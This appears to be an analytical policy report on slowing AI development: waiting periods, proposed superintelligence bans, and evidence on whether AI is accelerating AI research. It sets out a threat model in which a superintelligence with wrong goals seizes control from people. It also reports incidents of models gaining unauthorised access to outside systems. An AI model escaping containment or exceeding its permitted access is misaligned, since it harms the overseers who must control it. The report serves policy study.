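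Even for six generations, these totals are upper bounds on the delay that fixed-length waits could add, because researchers can continue capability work with older models during each wait. The company loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. If research with the older models runs at a fraction f of the speed possible with the new one, a wait of W days delays progress by W × (1 − f) days. When f is two-thirds, a 90-day wait delays progress by 30 days, and six such waits delay it by 180 days instead of 540. The delay is largest when each model is much better at research than the last, which is also when an intelligence explosion would be most dangerous.

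The exemption for safety research reduces the delay further. Under Anthropic's rule, security and alignment work can start as soon as the company approves a model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Some of that work may also improve capabilities, since a method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. Companies could also prepare experiments during a wait and run them when it ends, or train fewer, larger generations so that they wait less often.

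Lifland estimated the effect with a model of AI progress in which research can continue during the waits. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the proposed law, he assumed the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which he considers generous.

| Wait after each new model | Simple sum over six generations | Lifland: delay until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland: delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
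|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 360 to 540 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The columns are only roughly comparable because Lifland's milestones differ from Häggström's point of no return. Still, if Lifland is even approximately right, the initial waiting period would be much shorter than the year Amodei considers useful. Lifland supports the waiting period as a good first step but wants it to be longer.

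The waiting period need not provide the whole year or two, because the agency could extend it and capability thresholds could hold back a model until its safety measures were adequate. The safety exemption also has a benefit that neither calculation includes. For 60 to 90 days in each generation, a company's best model could work on safety but not on capabilities. If AI labour is becoming the main input to research, this could help safety catch up even when the delay is short. The proposal allows safety work during the wait but does not require it, so the benefit depends on whether companies use their models that way.

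### Too slow a brake

Häggström thinks the industry should stop rather than slow down. After the September essay, he compared it to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei wanted to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop the car. After the second essay, he said Amodei wanted to slow only to 85. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait unless its competitors do. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

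Amodei's answer is based on how close the competitors are. He writes that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind them. A single 90-day wait could erase a company's lead over its American rivals. He also thinks a leading company has more power to improve the rest of the industry, through what he calls a "race to the top". For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

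This is a reasonable argument against a long unilateral wait, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days instead of 30. Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz uses this concession to argue that by racing to set a good example, Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its own safety standards are still far too low to justify that trade-off.

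Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. He finds no explanation of why Anthropic should be able to build superintelligence safely, or of how Amodei would find out that it couldn't. The essay's closest reply is a promise to stop in that case, with no test specified for when to stop. Mowshowitz wants a better safety case and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined.

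He also complains that risk reports and tests have little force, since the large companies already test their models before release. Amodei has a better answer to this objection. Under his second principle, the government could block a training run after a bad result, which a company's own tests cannot do. The remaining weakness, which Lifland identifies, is that regulators would often have to act on disputed evidence.

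Häggström and Amodei also disagree about what extra time would achieve. Häggström thinks 84 days would mostly postpone a catastrophe that he considers likely under Amodei's plan, while Amodei thinks researchers could use them to make the catastrophe less likely. Who is right depends largely on how much more research alignment needs. If a year or two would be enough, strong pacing might provide it. Lifland thinks the research will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that no domestic slowdown can reduce the risk to the "very small" level Amodei promises.

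### Distrust of the regulator and of Anthropic

Other critics think the plan would give officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, for example, complains that nobody would align the regulator. According to Tech Trenches, the technology analyst Ben Thompson called the September proposal unrealistic and aimed mostly at political control of AI. These critics have some reason for concern, because the plan combines blocking powers with capability thresholds. Parekh considers this combination close to requiring a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even when no disaster was imminent.

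Amodei's safeguards are a defined administrative process and the option of licensed outside testers, but his main reply is that voluntary rules would be worse. One company that ignored them could endanger everyone, so he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. That is a reply to people who would rely on self-regulation, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who fear the government more than a careless company. They would want limits on the agency that Amodei has not yet spelled out, such as quick appeals and published reasons for each decision.

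Anthropic's 14-day rule illustrates his point about voluntary measures. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic has not said that anyone will log which jobs use a new model during the wait, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety research. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts. An embedded evaluator with access to the computing records could probably also check whether Anthropic observes the wait. Until one does, outsiders have to rely on the company's own account.

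Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, agrees with much of the second essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for its proposals. The draft bill the company circulated in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. An agency could not enforce Amodei's capability thresholds under that standard, because they are meant to stop a model before the danger is imminent.

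Amodei has since written that advocating for his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. To test this, Bullock proposes that somebody draft the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

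## The case for a pause or a ban

Amodei rejects a pause for now, while supporters of a pause or a ban think the evidence already justifies stopping, or that companies should have to prove safety before continuing. These supporters disagree about what to stop and for how long, and people in the public debate often treat three separate demands as one.

### A pause, a conditional prohibition and a permanent ban

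In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a fixed-term pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes the letter's demand that AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months", with a government moratorium if they refused. The signatories wanted companies to use the time to write shared safety protocols, but did not make the restart depend on whether the protocols worked. No leading company paused in response.

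The Statement on Superintelligence, which the same institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until two conditions are met, rather than for a fixed period. One is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the other is "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it. The Statement does not name anyone to judge whether either condition is met. It permits much that the 2023 letter would have stopped, because companies could keep training more capable models as long as they stayed short of superintelligence. The public could also block a system that every scientist thought safe by withholding its support.

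A permanent ban sets no conditions for lifting it. Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for one when he announced his bill on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A later Congress could repeal the ban, but anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would first have to win that vote. Some of the bill's supporters may not need the ban to be permanent. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports.

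Sanders had tried a less direct method in March, with a bill in the U.S. Congress to halt construction of new data centres until lawmakers passed protections against AI's dangers. The bill would have slowed the growth of computing power but left companies free to train new models in existing data centres.

### The argument for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has studied the control of advanced AI for more than two decades. In outline, they argue as follows:

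1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and if nobody stops them, one will eventually succeed.
2. Developers do not write a model's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the model's answers score well in training, and nobody can yet read from those numbers what the model will pursue.
3. Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with options it never had in training.
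4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore take control away from people, and it would be able enough to succeed.
5. Researchers can practise only on systems too weak to do this. Their methods have to work on the first system that could, because nobody would be left to correct a failure.
6. So nobody, anywhere, should build superintelligence with methods like today's.

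They illustrate the gap between training and goals with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and people later invented sweeteners with no calories. An observer of early humans would have had trouble predicting that, even though those humans already had a taste for sugar.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider their conclusion close to certain, which requires great confidence in every step of the argument. Someone who gave each of the first five claims an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at about 33%. That is far from certainty, but most people would refuse to board a plane with a 33% chance of crashing.

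Hinton and Bengio argue from a lower probability. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Bengio has said that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so even a small reduction in the risk would prevent many expected deaths. But this argument also needs evidence that a pause would reduce the risk. A pause that handed the lead to a more careless developer could increase it. The percentages are also personal judgments, because there are no past cases from which to calculate them.

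Sanders relies less on forecasts. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he told reporters it is irresponsible to let company leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. He fears a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, which would not require a superintelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, his office cites incidents this year at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models gained access to outside systems without permission. Those incidents are good evidence that companies cannot reliably contain their current models, but weaker evidence about whether research could solve the problem before models become much stronger.

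Critics of a pause or a ban reject different parts of the case:

| Claim | Who rejects it, and why |
|---|---|
| Developers cannot reliably control what a trained model pursues. | Jensen Huang thinks people can control AI systems because people build them. |
| Research on weaker models will not make a superintelligence safe in time. | Dario Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on such models could greatly reduce the risk. |
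| The danger is real enough to justify stopping. | Donald Trump calls warnings that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. |
| Stopping would do less harm than continuing. | Marc Andreessen counts the lives that any delay would cost. The blogger wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. |
| Governments could make everyone stop. | Noah Smith expects competition to defeat any ban. |

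Amodei's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is the hardest to settle by experiment. He could point to an alignment method that kept working as models improved, but they would answer that all of those models had been too weak to escape. More successes would make his view more plausible but would not test the case they worry about, a model capable of escaping. The dispute is therefore partly about who should bear the burden of proof.

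### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both bills went to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

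The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the first definition covers a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and the second covers one that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example of disempowerment. Because a system has to meet only one definition, one that was extraordinarily good at designing and spreading viruses might legally be a superintelligence even if it was poor at most other things.

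A separate, temporary pause would apply to advanced AI systems, generally those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Standard reports that during the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Read literally, this would prevent a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety fault, and would stop much alignment research, which often consists of fine-tuning a model and observing what changes.

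The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required rules. These conditions test whether the government is ready rather than whether anyone has learned to control advanced AI. An administration eager to resume AI development could hire quickly and write permissive rules, while one that never finished hiring would prolong the pause indefinitely.

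The bill's threshold would cover models far behind today's best. OpenAI has never published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, but Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. Today's leading models use about 10^27, or 100 times the threshold. The 2023 letter applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so the bill would stop some training that the letter would have allowed. One reason to set the threshold this low is that better algorithms now produce more capable models from the same computation, so a new model trained with as much computation as GPT-4 would probably outperform it by a wide margin. But if Congress wanted to pause only the leading models, it could set the threshold ten or more times higher.

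The bill bans precursors as well as superintelligence itself, and the ban on precursors could affect existing models immediately. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the text, which defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including hacking into computers, deceiving people, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a system's ability to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess or fund a system with even one of them, or deploy it, even internally.

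The first item on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, which is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. The sponsors say in their release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The magazine Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what frontier developers already have. This is a fair reading, given that Anthropic's systems do about a quarter of the company's research with only high-level supervision. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to alter such models instead of deleting them. Removing this capability would be difficult because a model uses many of the same skills for AI research as for ordinary programming.

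The new department would be a cabinet-level body with a board of scientific advisers. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public deployment. The department could order companies to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

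People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the industry for 10 years. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property, or be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The comparison partly rebuts Reason's complaint that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, since a law against building a bomb also applies before anything explodes. But bomb-makers need particular materials and know what they are building, while an AI developer may discover a forbidden ability only after training. Because recklessness would be enough for a conviction, a researcher who suspected such an ability and carried on might risk prison. A duty to test for listed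 abilities and report them promptly would give researchers a clearer way to stay within the law.

### Khanna's ban on self-improving AI

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a ban focused on the feedback loop. In late September he gave CNBC a summary of the Human Control Over AI Act, which he planned to introduce (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). It would prohibit models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The prohibition would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency had approved the activity. These details come from the summary, so a formal bill may differ.

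Khanna's agency would license both training and deployment. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. This part of the plan is close to Amodei's. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches or activity logs would face criminal penalties, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna said he drew on talks with safety nonprofits, including Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, rather than on AI executives' requests.

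The Sanders and Casar bill could make a model illegal for being able to do AI research, even if nobody used it for that. If Khanna's ban applies to the activity, a company could keep such a model and sell it to programmers, provided it did not let the model improve itself or its successors. This would preserve more of AI's benefits, but inspectors would have to know what the company's computers were doing each day, so enforcement would depend heavily on the auditors inside the labs.

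Khanna's ban would also need to define recursive self-improvement (RSI). A definition limited to full RSI, with no human involvement, would cover no existing system, and a company might stay legal by having an employee approve each step. If the definition included any use of AI to build better AI, the ban would stop work that every frontier developer now does. Casar also called for a "skinny bill" against RSI, in an interview released on 11 November, and thought it might win some Republican support. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but Reason found that it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

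### Can a law define superintelligence?

Vagueness matters more in a criminal law than in an open letter because American courts can strike down a statute that doesn't make clear what it forbids. The phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" could refer to the performance of an average adult or of the best expert in each field, and it is also unclear which tasks make up most domains. Nobody could safely run a direct test of whether a system is able to destroy humanity.

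The sponsors' revisions illustrate the problem. According to MeriTalk, their summary of 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI about as capable as people. The first definition might therefore have banned it. By 23 September the sponsors had changed "match or exceed" to "exceeds", and "a broad range" to "most domains".

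Trump told the United Nations in September that government documents would now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. This makes the vocabulary more confusing still, because federal papers could soon describe ordinary chatbots with a term nearly identical to "superintelligence".

Supporters of a ban can reply that legislators often set a general standard and leave an agency to specify the tests. The department could publish the tasks, the people to compare the system with, and the margin by which it must beat them. It could also regulate well before superintelligence, based on abilities that evaluators can measure, such as hacking. The list of precursors attempts this, but the phrase "could lead to" leaves much of the vagueness in place, since almost any improvement in general ability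 might lead to superintelligence. A closed list with a published test for each item would largely answer the objection. But it would also ban more systems that are useful, because limits that are easy to test have to be closer to the abilities of the systems companies sell today.

### A threshold that ages

Counting operations avoids these arguments about the meaning of intelligence, but the count becomes a worse measure of danger over time. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that takes 10^25 operations today would take only about 10^24 in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10^25 would no longer cover models that have it. The threshold would still cover large models that everyone had come to regard as routine.

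Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the department's secretary would adjust the threshold annually. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress starts at 10^26 operations and lets the relevant secretary propose a different definition. The second approach is more flexible, because a better measure may not involve computation. Both bills give an official considerable power over which companies the law covers, which will worry people who already distrust the regulator.

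Computation remains useful as a first filter because a company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts building a model, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. A computation threshold can therefore identify which projects need inspection, and later tests can show which of them should be allowed to continue. The threshold is much cruder as the main test for a pause.

### Work that moves abroad

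A ban in one country could send the work to another. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". His reply is a good answer to people who would leave safety to the companies, but it does not address the concern about China.

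The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to hinder its development elsewhere. Khanna's plan also includes both. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it.

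Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a national ban insufficient and want a worldwide halt under a treaty. But if they are right that superintelligence would kill everyone whoever built it, no country would gain by building it first, and moving the work abroad would not increase the danger. The objection is stronger against Hinton and Bengio's case. A government that puts the risk of disaster at 10% might rather let its own developers take that risk than leave it to a rival, especially if it thinks its developers would be more careful. To persuade that government to stop alone, supporters of a ban would need evidence that the rival would stop too or would take a long time to catch up.

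## Has an intelligence explosion begun, and how would anyone know?

On the public evidence, an intelligence explosion had probably not begun by early December 2026. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its own AI was probably the main reason. That is a large change, but an explosion would compress years of progress into months. It is much less clear whether the doubling is a one-time gain or an early stage of a process that will keep speeding up. The answer affects how urgent a waiting period, a pause or a reporting law is, and outsiders can't work it out because the companies hold most of the data.

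### How the loop could feed itself

Chan and colleagues set out the argument that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. AI systems that get better at research add to a company's effective research workforce. That workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The company needs no new chips for this, because more efficient software lets it run more AI researchers on the chips it has.

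AI systems could do the work of far more researchers than the thousands frontier developers now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. In one test of research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's models.

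A larger workforce would not necessarily make much faster progress, because several things could hold it back:

- Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and extra researchers often duplicate one another's work.
- Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If these tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether they must, because small tests sometimes predict large-scale results well.
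- Models need data. The supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028. In coding and mathematics, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers, but biology may still depend on slow experiments.
- Some tasks may resist automation. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, research could go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI did the rest.
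- Some processes, such as training runs of three months or more, take a long time whoever manages them.

Chan and colleagues think AI research could overcome these obstacles, but they have direct measurements for few of them. They know of no data on which tasks will resist automation and no direct evidence of how much slow processes would matter.

### What r measures

Researchers use a number called the returns to research effort, or r, to compare the growth of the workforce with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues apply it to the period after AI has taken over all AI research, and assume the supply of chips stays roughly constant.

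- If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the growing workforce. Each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last, and progress fades.
- If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same rate.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. This continues only while r stays above 1, and physical limits must eventually bring it lower.

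In the model, software quality A grows at the rate dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which means their ratio, r = λ/β, is above 1.

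Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research and arrived at central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.
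3. Better software now doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6.
4. Progress is ten times as fast as today after about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months, or roughly 1.5 years.
5. At that pace, a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

The 1.5 years would start only when AI had taken over all AI research, which has not happened. The result also depends heavily on r. With β kept at 1.01, the same acceleration would take about 2.6 years if r were 1.2 and about nine months if r were 1.9. The 90% ranges around the three estimates are wider still, and two of them extend below 1, where progress would slow down.

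The estimates may be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly in the years they cover, so some gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips, in which case the true r would be lower. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which is a rough proxy. Economists have tested this type of growth model at rates of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it still works when software quality doubles every few weeks.

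Training time is another problem for the illustration, because its ninth doubling would take only about 15 days, much less than a large training run. Companies would have to achieve several doublings with each new model or make most of their improvements without a full run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows mathematically that progress can shoot up towards infinity within a finite time only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks towards zero. Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end once developers can't shorten that time any further. By then, progress could already be too fast for a government that needs years to respond.

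The calculation shows that an explosion is plausible if research is fully automated and there are no other obstacles. The calculation is weak evidence about when an explosion would start or how fast it would be.

### What Anthropic's data show

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its research AI does with only high-level human supervision. The index rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% by August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders cannot repeat them. The index also measures AI's share of the work rather than how much faster the research goes. AI probably takes over the easiest tasks first, which may save less time than the percentage suggests.

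Evidence about speed comes mainly from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length. METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

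The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also weighed the other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

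People who could see only the public models had much less evidence of the change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, contribute to the steeper trend. Mowshowitz writes that from the public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and then a return to the old pace.

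METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, then without its AI Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. However, METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

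The 80% figure is a judgement, and outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

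Even the full evidence might not establish how large the effect is. The index uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent change look larger. Still, METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, and its team had not expected substantial acceleration. It is therefore fairly credible that some speed-up occurred, but the 80% figure is much less certain.

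### From faster coding to faster progress

Employees' estimates are far higher than METR's. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they reported with an earlier model a few months before. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and a faster employee does not make the company faster by the same amount.

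Another estimate is based on the amount of code written. Anthropic contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. For example, if AI writes longer code for the same job, the eightfold rise overstates how much more work people have done with it.

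Doubling each researcher's output would not double a company's progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering produces only a 1.15- to 1.2-fold speed-up overall. Engineering is only one part of research labour, and research also depends on computing power for experiments. The better algorithms that research produces account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and larger training runs and more data provide the rest. These percentages are guesses, but the reasoning explains how staff can honestly report enormous gains while the company moves only somewhat faster. If METR is right about Anthropic, the overall speed-up there has already grown well beyond 1.2-fold.

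Controlled experiments would avoid many of these problems, and METR has tried two. In the first half of 2025, it found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. It began a new experiment that August with more developers and newer tools, but by February 2026 it considered the results unreliable. More and more developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who depend most on AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would tend to underestimate AI's benefits.

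### Reasons to doubt that the loop sustains itself

In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues define an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Chan and colleagues relied on this analysis when they judged in September that automation had not yet brought large enough gains for an explosion.

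METR's findings do not establish that Anthropic has reached that level. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, though the growth had not sped up. A company that keeps adding chips to its research can progress faster with AI's help and still slow down once its chip supply levels off. To test whether the loop sustains itself, investigators would need to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more computing power.

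People also remain necessary to the work. Anthropic staff told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

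These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they give some support to both sides, since agents have improved quickly but still fail at most tasks of half a day or more. Longer projects require people to choose what to work on and to notice when an approach is failing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that its models could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large weaknesses in choosing goals.

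METR tested autonomous AI research on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and found only small gains. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models each tried to improve an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The best two sped it up by about 1% and 1.5%, while people spend an estimated $2,500 for each 1%. The contest isn't typical of frontier research, and the models were weaker than those Anthropic was using by October. But the test does show that agents can be good programmers and still add little once people have found the easy improvements.

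Capabilities can also jump for reasons other than recursive self-improvement (RSI). When Anthropic developed Mythos Preview, a model that improved sharply on its predecessors, it interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the key advances without significant help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling this its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly. Someone who saw only the model's scores might have attributed the jump to RSI.

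### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold for dramatic acceleration, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Luisa Rodriguez reports that by then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In an August report, the company said it did not believe it had reached this threshold. METR concluded that the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

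Anthropic's published estimates rose over the following weeks. In September, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and its later documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy together imply that the company has crossed its threshold. The index alone cannot confirm this, because its confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

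METR had already questioned Anthropic's judgement of its own position in May, when it reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research. The report had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but METR did not think it adequately supported this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how staff used the model. This does not mean that Anthropic acted in bad faith, but the threshold is supposed to trigger costly precautions, which gives the company a reason to read uncertain evidence favourably.

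### Why researchers disagree

Field and colleagues interviewed the 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of the evidence above existed. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas.

Company researchers and academics could each be misreading the evidence. Company researchers saw rapid progress first-hand and saw old objections fail, but people who already believe in an explosion may be more likely to join those companies, which also have investors to impress. Academics have less access to the best systems, and one PhD student said raising the subject could damage an academic's reputation. A researcher at a frontier company thought academics also feared losing funding.

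The participants disagreed less than it first appears. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 16 interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, citing computing power more often than data. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. Anthropic's account of its models in June fits that expectation.

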